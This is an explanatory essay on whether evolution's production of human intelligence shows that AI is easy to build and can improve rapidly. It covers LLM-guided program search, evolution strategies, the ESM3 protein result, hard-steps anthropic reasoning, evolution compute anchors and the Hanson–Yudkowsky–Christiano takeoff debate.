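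Progress in AI also depends on hardware. The same report estimates that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, greater spending on hardware 2.5, and more efficient algorithms 3. Measured in doublings, better hardware and greater spending account for more than half of this growth. Because the effort behind AI has been rising too, its progress over time is no better a guide to returns than hominin brain growth is.

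Machines could gain a large one-time advantage from not having the limits that brains have. This would make every step of improvement easier than it would otherwise be, but would not by itself stop each step from being harder than the last.

### Search that knows something about the problem

In experiments with computer programs, researchers can compare deliberate design with blind selection by counting how many candidates each has to test. They can also keep the test the same and change only how much knowledge goes into each new candidate.

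In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Gordon and colleagues compared random mutation with changes proposed by a language model. They put up to five bugs in a short program that reports whether the sum of four binary digits is odd or even. Four of the bugs were misnamed variables and the fifth was a wrong number. Each method had to fix all the bugs in a single change.

Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each added bug, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. If a random change had a 1 in 20 chance of fixing each bug, for example, the chance of fixing all five at once would be 1 in 3.2 million. The language model, which had learned from changes that human programmers made to their code, could fix all five bugs. Its success rate fell noticeably only when the bugs included the wrong number as well as the misnamed variables.

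This is the same problem that slows the evolution of parts that are useless without each other, and knowledge of how programs work largely removes it. But the test gave no credit for fixing only some of the bugs, which made it especially hard for random mutation. The program was also simple and of a familiar kind, so the result shows how much knowledge helps when the right answer is close to something people have written before.

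Later systems applied the idea to unsolved problems. A computer picks a program from a store of earlier attempts, a language model proposes a change, and an automatic test scores the result, which can then serve as a starting point for more changes. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch, a system that used this method to beat the best known results on some mathematical problems. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) described a successor that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

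FunSearch used millions of proposals from small language models, and larger models did not help. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of proposals, and it did better as its language models improved. But the two systems differed in other ways too. AlphaEvolve could rewrite hundreds of lines of code instead of 10 to 20, and it gave its language models much more information about the problem and earlier attempts.

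Fewer trials do not always mean less computing. A FunSearch test had to run within about 20 minutes on one processor, while an AlphaEvolve test could take around 100 hours of computing. At those limits, a million FunSearch tests would take as many hours as about 3,300 AlphaEvolve tests. Still, the figures suggest that each AlphaEvolve proposal was much more likely to be useful.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reduced the number of tests further. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The system beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 tests, while earlier systems typically needed thousands.

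They also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The search did worst when every proposal started from the original program and ignored the results so far. Always starting from the best program found so far worked well at first but soon stalled. The most successful approach favored high-scoring programs as starting points but sometimes chose others, especially those with few descendants. Rejecting near-copies of earlier programs before testing them also helped a great deal.

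Other teams found similar benefits. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that a simpler evolutionary search needed more than twice as many tests as its full method to do equally well on the 26-circle problem. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) let the language model consult published research between attempts. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the best score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with the research and to 0.797 without it. The research made less difference on a circle-packing task, where the score rose from 0.389 to 2.981 with it and to 2.735 without it.

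These results support Yudkowsky's claim that foresight and learned abstraction make search far more efficient. They also show that foresight does not replace selection, since the best systems still try many candidates, discard most of them, and keep a varied population in case the current best one can't be improved further. These systems depend on an automatic score, which Novikov and colleagues acknowledge rules out tasks that need manual experiments.

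The experiments give less support to the idea that returns stay steady as a design improves. ShinkaEvolve's score on the circle problem rose quickly at first and then in small steps. Some slowdown was inevitable, because there is a limit to how well 26 circles can fit in a square. When Lange and colleagues started from strong solutions to ten programming-contest problems, they gained only about 2.3% on average, and the new programs stayed close to the old ones. Informed search made improvements on these problems easier to find, but they still became harder to find as the solutions got better.

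### Gradients and random changes

An automatic process produces most of a modern AI system. Engineers choose the system's structure, its training data and a measure of success, and the process then adjusts billions of numbers called parameters. It has no foresight, but it uses information that natural selection lacks. At each step, it calculates the gradient, the combination of small changes to all the parameters that improves the score fastest. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the model.

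Evolution strategies are a blinder alternative. The computer makes many copies of a model, changes every parameter of each copy slightly at random, and scores the copies. It then moves the original toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

Selecting among random changes ought to work less well as models grow. In a model with d parameters, only about 1/√d of a typical random change points along the gradient. With 7 billion parameters, that is one part in 84,000. Averaging over N scored copies improves the proportion to about √(N/d), so finding a direction that is mostly right takes roughly as many trials as there are parameters. *Hyper-ES* (2026) adds that a long series of steps in irrelevant directions can carry a model far from where its original training left it.

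In practice, evolution strategies have done much better than this suggests. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies per step on models with at most a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used 30 copies on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The paper compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of training, which uses gradients to make successful answers more likely.

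| Model | Correct before training (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) | Evolution strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies did best on all seven models tested, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. But this does not show that random changes beat gradients in general. The test was a single arithmetic task, and reinforcement learning had to estimate its gradient from a score that arrives only after the model has finished its answer.

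In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) investigated why so few copies are enough. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, nearly all 30 altered copies were worse than the original at each step, yet the original kept improving.

This is possible because the copies are all changed by almost exactly the same amount. Changes of that size lower the score of every copy, but they lower it less if they lean in a useful direction. The differences between bad copies therefore still contain information. Averaging them preserves the useful part of the movement and cancels much of the rest. In simplified form, the expected gain from one step is:

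gain ≈ aG − a²C/(2N)

Here a is the step size, G is the benefit of moving in the useful direction, and C measures how sharply the score falls in all directions combined. N, the number of copies, affects only the penalty. Once the penalty is small, extra copies add almost nothing. In the Sudoku experiment, this happened at about 30 copies.

Such a step moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. Each step is as badly aimed as the argument about d implies, but the error evidently does less harm than expected, because most directions hardly affect a language model's performance.

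Averaging is roughly like recombination in sexual species. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best copy, with its changes scaled down to the usual step size. The model still improved, but more slowly than when all 30 copies contributed.

The number of copies needed varies with the task. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two copies can be enough, depending on how detailed the score is and how the computer rescales it. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that many copies are necessary for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model acquires most of its abilities.

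The striking results come from models already trained with gradients. Random search was good at adjusting abilities that were largely in place, and selection may have enlarged the primate brain in the same way. But these results don't show that random search could have produced the models' abilities with as little compute.

### A protein 500 million years away

In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced that its AI model ESM3 had designed a glowing protein, a result the company equated to "over 500 million years of natural evolution". The work appeared in *Science* in January 2025. The figure seems to directly measure how far design outdoes selection.

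Green fluorescent protein (GFP) comes from jellyfish and is a chain of more than 200 amino acids. After the chain folds into a barrel, the atoms at its center rearrange themselves into a part that absorbs blue light and gives off green. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* explains that no other known family of proteins does this, so the ability is probably hard to evolve.

The company gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids from the core of natural GFP, and the model generated the rest. The team made and tested 96 of its designs. *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that about 17 of 88 glowed. One of these was very different from any natural protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to develop its glow. Starting from that design, ESM3 produced another 96, and the brightest was about as bright as natural GFPs. This protein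 differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 positions.

The team based the figure of 500 million years on that difference. Natural GFPs that are about as different from each other separated hundreds of millions of years ago, and the team used their rate of change to estimate how long the new protein would have taken to diverge. The figure measures how different the new protein is, but nobody knows how long selection would take to produce a new GFP if there were a reason to favor one. Many changes make no difference to how well a protein works, so the proteins of two coral lineages can drift apart for 500 million years and still glow much as they did at the start. The new protein is also no brighter than the natural ones.

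Evolutionary biologist Tiffany Taylor raised another objection. According to Live Science's *New glowing molecule invented by AI would have taken 500 million years*, she thinks models like ESM3 will allow protein engineering that evolution cannot achieve, but notes that the claim covers only individual proteins. ESM3's design only had to glow in a laboratory, whereas a mutation in a living animal has to work alongside thousands of other proteins and survive many stages of selection.

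ESM3 also relied heavily on evolution's results. It learned by filling in missing parts of billions of natural proteins, which the abstract of *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, the paper on the model, describes as training on "evolutionary data". *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, a review, notes that the model's designs are often biased toward known protein families. For GFP, the model also built around the core of a natural example.

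Even so, finding a working protein so far from known ones in two rounds of 96 tests is impressive. Random guessing would almost certainly have failed, because there are about 10²⁹⁸ possible chains of that length. Natural selection did not search all of them either, since it modified proteins that already worked. ESM3 could make many coordinated changes at once because it had learned from existing proteins which combinations tend to work together.

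Engineers can therefore use part of evolution's head start. They can train a model on natural proteins, or on text written by people, without repeating the evolution that produced them. But none of those examples come from a mind more intelligent than a human's. To go well beyond the examples, engineers need new information from trials, such as AlphaEvolve's automatic tests or the 192 proteins that EvolutionaryScale made and measured.

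## Does the fact that intelligence evolved show that it is easy to build?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight and with the resources of one planet. If engineers can search for designs at least as well as selection does, they should need no more effort than selection did. This argument puts an upper limit on how hard a human-level mind is to build, whether or not each step toward that mind was harder than the last. But it fails if human intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck.

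*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two forms of the argument. The first is that evolution's success suggests that producing intelligence is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably manage it by some method of their own. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution by running selection among simulated creatures on a fast enough computer. Both assume that human intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve.

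### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, in a universe large enough for this to happen somewhere. In both cases, everyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, it seems that we cannot infer from our existence which case is true.

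Researchers disagree about how to correct for the effect. The question belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know the setup, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

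Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. After heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are, so finding yourself in one of those ten rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as likely, and your room number brings the odds back to even.

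The self-sampling assumption supports the objection about luck. If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every one of them finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, however rare that is. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us, and this outweighs almost any evidence that it is hard to evolve. But SIA does not favor extremely easy evolution, because most civilizations would then arise earlier in their planets' histories than ours did, and some might have settled Earth before humans evolved.

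The upper-limit argument would hold under SIA, but anyone who accepted SIA and gave even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also consider what we can infer from the evolutionary record under SSA.

### Crows, octopuses and dolphins

The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence required, but not that other animals evolved anything similar. If an ability evolved several times independently (convergent evolution), it was probably not extremely hard to evolve.

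The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our lineage split from the crows' about 300 million years ago and from the elephants' about 100 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution probably did not need extreme luck to get from the first nervous systems to minds like those of crows, elephants and dolphins.

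This evidence has limits. A crow's brain may solve problems by methods that do not extend to human-level thinking, much as a chess program's methods do not extend to conversation. All these animals also inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so convergence cannot show whether neurons were hard to evolve. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

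No other animal has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented this by taking over the niche first. This explanation may not apply to dolphins and whales, since a very intelligent species without hands might never develop the technology to crowd out others. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists three possibilities that fit the evidence from animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, evolving it from minds like those of chimpanzees or crows may be very hard, or the worm-like ancestor may by luck have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

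### Picking locks in an hour

The timing of evolution can also help us judge whether intelligence arose by luck. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans took billions of years to appear and that Earth's habitable lifetime is also billions of years. This is a surprising coincidence if evolution and the aging of the Sun are unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect Earth to be younger. If it usually took far longer than a planet stays habitable, it would appear on only a few lucky planets, and often late in their habitable lives.

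Carter concluded that our evolution included at least one hard step, a transition so unlikely that the expected wait for it exceeds the time available. The hardest steps need not have taken the longest, as Hanson (1998) explained in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* with an example about locks.

In Hanson's thought experiment, someone has an hour to open five combination locks in order, guessing at random without remembering earlier guesses. The locks have one to five dials and would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open on average. We hear only about successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the locks took about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. From these times we could tell that the first two locks were easier, but not that the fifth was 100 times as hard as the third.

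Suppose someone has an hour to open a lock by guessing, and the chance of a lucky guess is the same in every minute until the lock opens. If the lock is very hard, it will almost certainly still be closed at the end of the hour, so a success is about as likely to come in the first minute as in the last. Successful attempts therefore take about half an hour on average, and making the lock even harder barely changes that.

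| Average time with no limit | Chance of success within an hour | Average time of successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | over 99.9% | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 63% | 25 minutes |
| 10 hours | 10% | 29.5 minutes |
| 100 hours | 1% | 30 minutes |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9 billion | 30 minutes |

Among attempts that open n hard locks in a row within an hour, each lock takes an average of 1/(n + 1) of the hour, and the same average time is left at the end.

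Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. If hard steps typically took about as long as the time remaining, there can have been only a few. Carter at first thought that Earth would stay habitable much longer, so he allowed one or two hard steps. He revised the number in a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

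Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. This figure follows if humans appeared four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. The chance of finishing n hard steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n, and 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck could have sped up a few great transitions, but that ordinary evolution must have been able to make the hundreds or thousands of smaller improvements between them at roughly the pace we observe. This matters for Yudkowsky's argument because it means the selection effect probably does not hide a long series of extremely unlikely improvements in hominin brains.

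### Was the human mind a hard step?

The roughly three million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans are very short for a hard step. Suppose there were five hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years. The average wait for each would be about 900 million years, and the chance that a particular wait lasted three million years or less would be about 5 × 3/5,500, or 0.3%. Two hard steps are similarly unlikely to have both happened in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

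Those six million years could still include one hard step, because the wait for it could have begun much earlier. If many kinds of animal could have evolved human-like intelligence, the wait began hundreds of millions of years ago and happened to end with hominins. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, counts the emergence of humans as an unlikely step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. The short interval is evidence against a hard step only if the wait could not have begun until something like *Australopithecus* existed.

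Even then, the evidence is weaker if the opportunity was brief. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added catastrophes and evolutionary dead ends to Carter's model and found that hard steps could then happen quickly or close together. For example, if apes like *Australopithecus* usually died out within a few million years, an unlikely change in their brains would have had to happen within that time. Similarly, if someone has only five minutes to open a very hard lock, they will rarely succeed, but when they do, it will take them two and a half minutes on average.

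The timing therefore makes a long chain of lucky breaks in hominin evolution unlikely, but it does not rule out a single one, such as the origin of language.

### Rare events or a slow planet

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used the dates of the origin of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and human intelligence to estimate how improbable these major steps were. They assumed almost no knowledge of how long each step takes on average, giving equal weight to every tenfold range from the time a bacterium needs to divide up to 10¹⁹ years.

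These assumptions gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. After the researchers took the dates into account, the probability fell to 0.03%. They concluded that intelligent life is probably extremely rare.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The dates are good evidence against very fast steps, but we cannot use them to tell an average wait of a trillion years from one of a trillion trillion, just as we cannot use successful attempts to tell very hard locks apart. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues lowered the longest average wait they allowed to 40 billion years in a version with three steps, they still found only a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 10% chance of producing intelligence. They consider so low a maximum unreasonable, but acknowledge that accepting SIA would undermine their conclusion.

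Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. In their view, each transition happened fairly readily once the environment allowed it, but Earth's environment took billions of years to change. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen level. Oxygen did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for only the last 9% or so of Earth's history. Open fires need more oxygen, about 88% of today's level.

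Mills and colleagues also question a common reason for thinking the transitions improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. An early success may have prevented later ones by occupying the niche, and other successes may have left no trace. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Many biologists thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a different photosynthetic bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of this amoeba are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and then died out, we would probably never have learned of them.

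They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and the late rise of oxygen may not be enough to replace it as an explanation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last steps were impossible until oxygen levels rose. This made fast steps more plausible, but the probability that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving was still above 60%.

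In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson (2025) accepts that any one transition might have been delayed until conditions were right. He objects that this would not explain why the transitions are spaced fairly evenly, why the gaps are about as long as the time Earth has left, or why we see no sign of civilizations elsewhere.

Watson combines the two views by suggesting that oxygen-producing photosynthesis and eukaryotes were hard steps, each followed by a long delay while the planet changed. If the delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best estimate of the number of hard steps, counting the emergence of humans as one, falls from four to between two and three.

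This dispute matters much more for the search for alien life than for AI. Engineers can draw power from the electricity grid, so they do not need to reinvent photosynthesis or the eukaryotic cell. Even if those steps were astronomically improbable, a mind could still be easy to build. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver makes a related argument, which Hanson discusses in a letter in Inference, that we can infer little about life elsewhere from the low odds of Earth's particular transitions unless that life has to go through the same ones.

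For engineers, the important steps are those between the first neurons and human thought. Convergent evolution suggests that the earlier steps were not extremely hard. It is less clear how hard language was to evolve, because no other species has anything as flexible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that it may have required a particular combination of gene variants that had no benefit separately. Language would then have been very unlikely to evolve, but engineers can combine parts deliberately, and language models have learned to use language from text.

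### The computing power needed to repeat evolution

The second form of the upper-limit argument requires a computer that could repeat evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated how powerful it would have to be. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with about 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time.

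The published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although these inputs seem to put the low end nearer 10³⁴. Over a year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds), the published range comes to 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report on when AI might transform the world. Known as the evolution anchor, it treats the typical animal in our evolutionary past as something like a tiny worm, with a nervous system that performs about 10⁴ operations per second:

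10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

The time is roughly a billion years, rounded down to a power of ten.

The largest training runs of AI models are still far smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, is at about 1.3 × 10²⁷, according to the LessWrong commentary *model size scaling in 2023 2031*. The evolution anchor is about 77 trillion times that. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would take another 20 years to reach the anchor, and growth may well slow before then.

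The anchor could be too low, because it counts only the computation in nervous systems. Evolution tested each animal in the real world, but engineers would have to simulate an environment. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simulation accurate down to the smallest physical details would be utterly infeasible. They doubt that engineers would need one, since a simpler environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Luck could also increase the computation needed. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, engineers would have to repeat the process about a million times on average, which would take 10⁴⁷ operations.

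The anchor could also be far too high. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could greatly reduce the computation needed for the search, but they cannot say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed is almost no help in estimating how much engineers will need. He compares such estimates to reasoning that because the brain runs on about 20 watts, human-level AI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. This is a strong objection to using the anchor to predict when AI will reach the human level, but a weaker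 one to using it as an upper limit, which requires only that engineers could fall back on evolution's method if nothing better worked.

Later progress supports Yudkowsky on the forecast. Models trained with around 10²⁷ operations, a tiny fraction of the anchor, already outperform people at many intellectual tasks. But these models learned from text written by people, so they don't show how much computation engineers would have needed to produce the same abilities from scratch.

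### The cost of the next step

We can't infer how quickly machines would improve beyond the human level from an upper limit on the computation needed to reach it. Suppose that evolution reached the human level in ten equal gains in intelligence and used 10⁴¹ operations in total. If every gain took the same number of operations, each took 10⁴⁰, and the next might take 10⁴⁰ as well. If each gain took ten times as many operations as the one before, the tenth took about 9 × 10⁴⁰, and the next would take about 9 × 10⁴¹, nine times as many as the first ten together. The total up to the human level is the same in both cases, but a machine improving itself would need 90 times as many operations for the next gain in the second case.

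## Did genes or culture make humans so much more capable than other apes?

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has nearly all the same parts. Yet humans have built cities, vaccines and spacecraft, while wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. If brain evolution accounts for that whole difference, a small improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it can do, and a machine that improved itself might make similar gains. But people also learn from each other and from earlier generations. To the extent that humans owe their success to knowledge that built up after their brains had evolved, that success is poor evidence of how much improving a mind increases its abilities.

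Neither genes nor culture alone made humans so much more capable than other apes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and people lived by hunting and gathering for the first 96% of that time, until farming began about 12,000 years ago. Any changes in the brain since then are far too small to explain why people now have computers. But chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to read or farm, even though the same knowledge surrounds them.

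### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their main exchange in late 2008 and a live debate in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson thought humans succeeded largely because they accumulated and shared knowledge. He saw the arrival of humans, farming and industry as sudden increases in the rate of growth, and expected AI to bring another.

Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly settles the question in advance. Hanson replied that the concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

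Yudkowsky agreed that accumulation matters. A cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. Humans can make a huge range of things, and their inventions become more complex over time because people pass on skills through language and writing.

But Yudkowsky thought that people give the brain too little credit because they don't notice it working. For example, advice to test ideas by experiment is valuable only to people, since a chimpanzee can't use it. He also noted that no known training can turn an arbitrary person into Albert Einstein, which he took as a sign that a few small genetic differences can have a large effect. That example is weaker, because Einstein may have had an unusually good copy of the common human design, as in Grace's comparison with rocket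 cars.

Hanson later said, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that culture and language seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. This is surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's view, since both think that small changes to the brain had very large effects. They disagree about whether those changes made each mind far more powerful or mainly allowed many minds to pool what they knew.

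Hanson also told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view. The human brain largely kept its proportions as it evolved to be larger, which fits his view, but its wiring may have changed in important ways.

Hanson expects progress in AI to consist of many small advances because most innovation does. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. In the same interview he put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too long. But small advances can add up quickly, so a bad forecast of the date does not show that progress comes in large jumps.

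### Henrich's loop between genes and culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that genes and culture drove each other's evolution. As early humans accumulated useful knowledge about cooking, hunting and tools, those who learned it well had more surviving children. Brains grew and became better at learning from others, so the next generations could accumulate still more. Henrich thinks that without this stock of knowledge, individual humans would not be much more intelligent in general than other apes.

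Most species never enter this loop because it is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it benefits an animal only if there is plenty worth learning, but a large stock of knowledge can build up only among animals that already learn well.

Henrich suggests that living on the ground helped our ancestors past this obstacle. It freed their hands and made it easier to find tools that others had left behind. Predators also forced them into larger groups, where they could watch and copy more individuals. Lasting bonds between mates then gave children more known relatives, who could help feed them through a long childhood. Henrich acknowledges that this part of the account is speculative.

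An experiment comparing young children with apes supports the idea that humans specialize in learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. In tests about objects, quantities and causes, the children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. In tests of social skills, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children averaged about 74% and the apes 33 to 36%.

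The children's advantage at that age was therefore mostly social. But the experimenters were human, which may have made the social tests harder for the apes. The comparison also cannot show how much of adults' greater reasoning skill comes from teaching and how much from many more years of brain development.

In Henrich's loop, good learners gained more as there was more to learn, so selection on brains could have strengthened enough to hide diminishing returns.

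### Christiano's argument about what selection favored

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote the essay *Takeoff speeds* in 2018, replaced Hanson as the leading gradualist. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even in this "slow" scenario the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

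Christiano argues that people will build a slightly worse AI before they build an extremely powerful one, and that the slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample. Their brains resemble a somewhat worse version of ours, but their effect on the world is tiny compared with ours.

Christiano argues that natural selection favored chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which depended only slightly on being good at technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but selection would have favored those changes only weakly. Selection does not favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge that helps the whole group.

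In the human lineage, conditions changed and selection began to favor these neglected abilities, so they could improve quickly. Similarly, a good sprinter who takes up the long jump may improve by a metre in a few weeks, without a sudden gain in physical fitness, because most of the necessary strength and speed is already there.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily, even if there are abrupt changes in abilities that nobody is trying to improve.

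He also argues that this explanation limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that his explanation is right, and that if so, a jump like the human one would have occurred even if progress in intelligence is normally smooth. Then the jump is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely if intelligence naturally comes in large jumps as it is if progress is normally smooth. Someone who initially gave the large-jumps view a 20% chance should raise it to no more than about 45%.

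In a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that the path to general ability should look somewhat different when people aim for it directly. But he called Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason why AI might not repeat the human jump without showing that progress will be smooth.

Yudkowsky also thinks the jump reveals something about possible minds, regardless of what selection favored. He says that in some places a small change produces a large gain in ability: "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side." Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip handaxes and outwit rivals. With few genetic changes, they could design nuclear power plants, even though no ancestor had ever benefited from skill at nuclear physics.

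This is a good reason to think such a place exists somewhere between apes and humans, but a weaker reason to expect another above the human level. A nuclear plant is also the work of thousands of people using centuries of recorded knowledge, so judging by one greatly overstates what the genetic changes did for a single mind.

AI's development since then fits Christiano's expectation fairly well, because systems became useful in many fields before they matched people in all of them. Yudkowsky had already granted in the discussion that systems such as GPT-3, an early large language model, were broader than an animal at a comparable stage, though shallower than a chimpanzee. His view allows for a period of shallow but useful systems before a jump, so the success of these systems does not refute it.

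### Ngo's doubts

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that Christiano's argument depends on two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second a 30% chance. If the two were independent, there would be a 15% chance that both are true.

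To judge the first claim, Ngo considered why no other animal has anything close to human culture. He gave a 45% chance that the main reason is that evolution didn't select directly for cultural skills in other animals. This explanation best fits Christiano's argument. Language, for example, needs both a speaker and a listener, and speakers may lie. But Ngo noted that many animals evolved other forms of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives.

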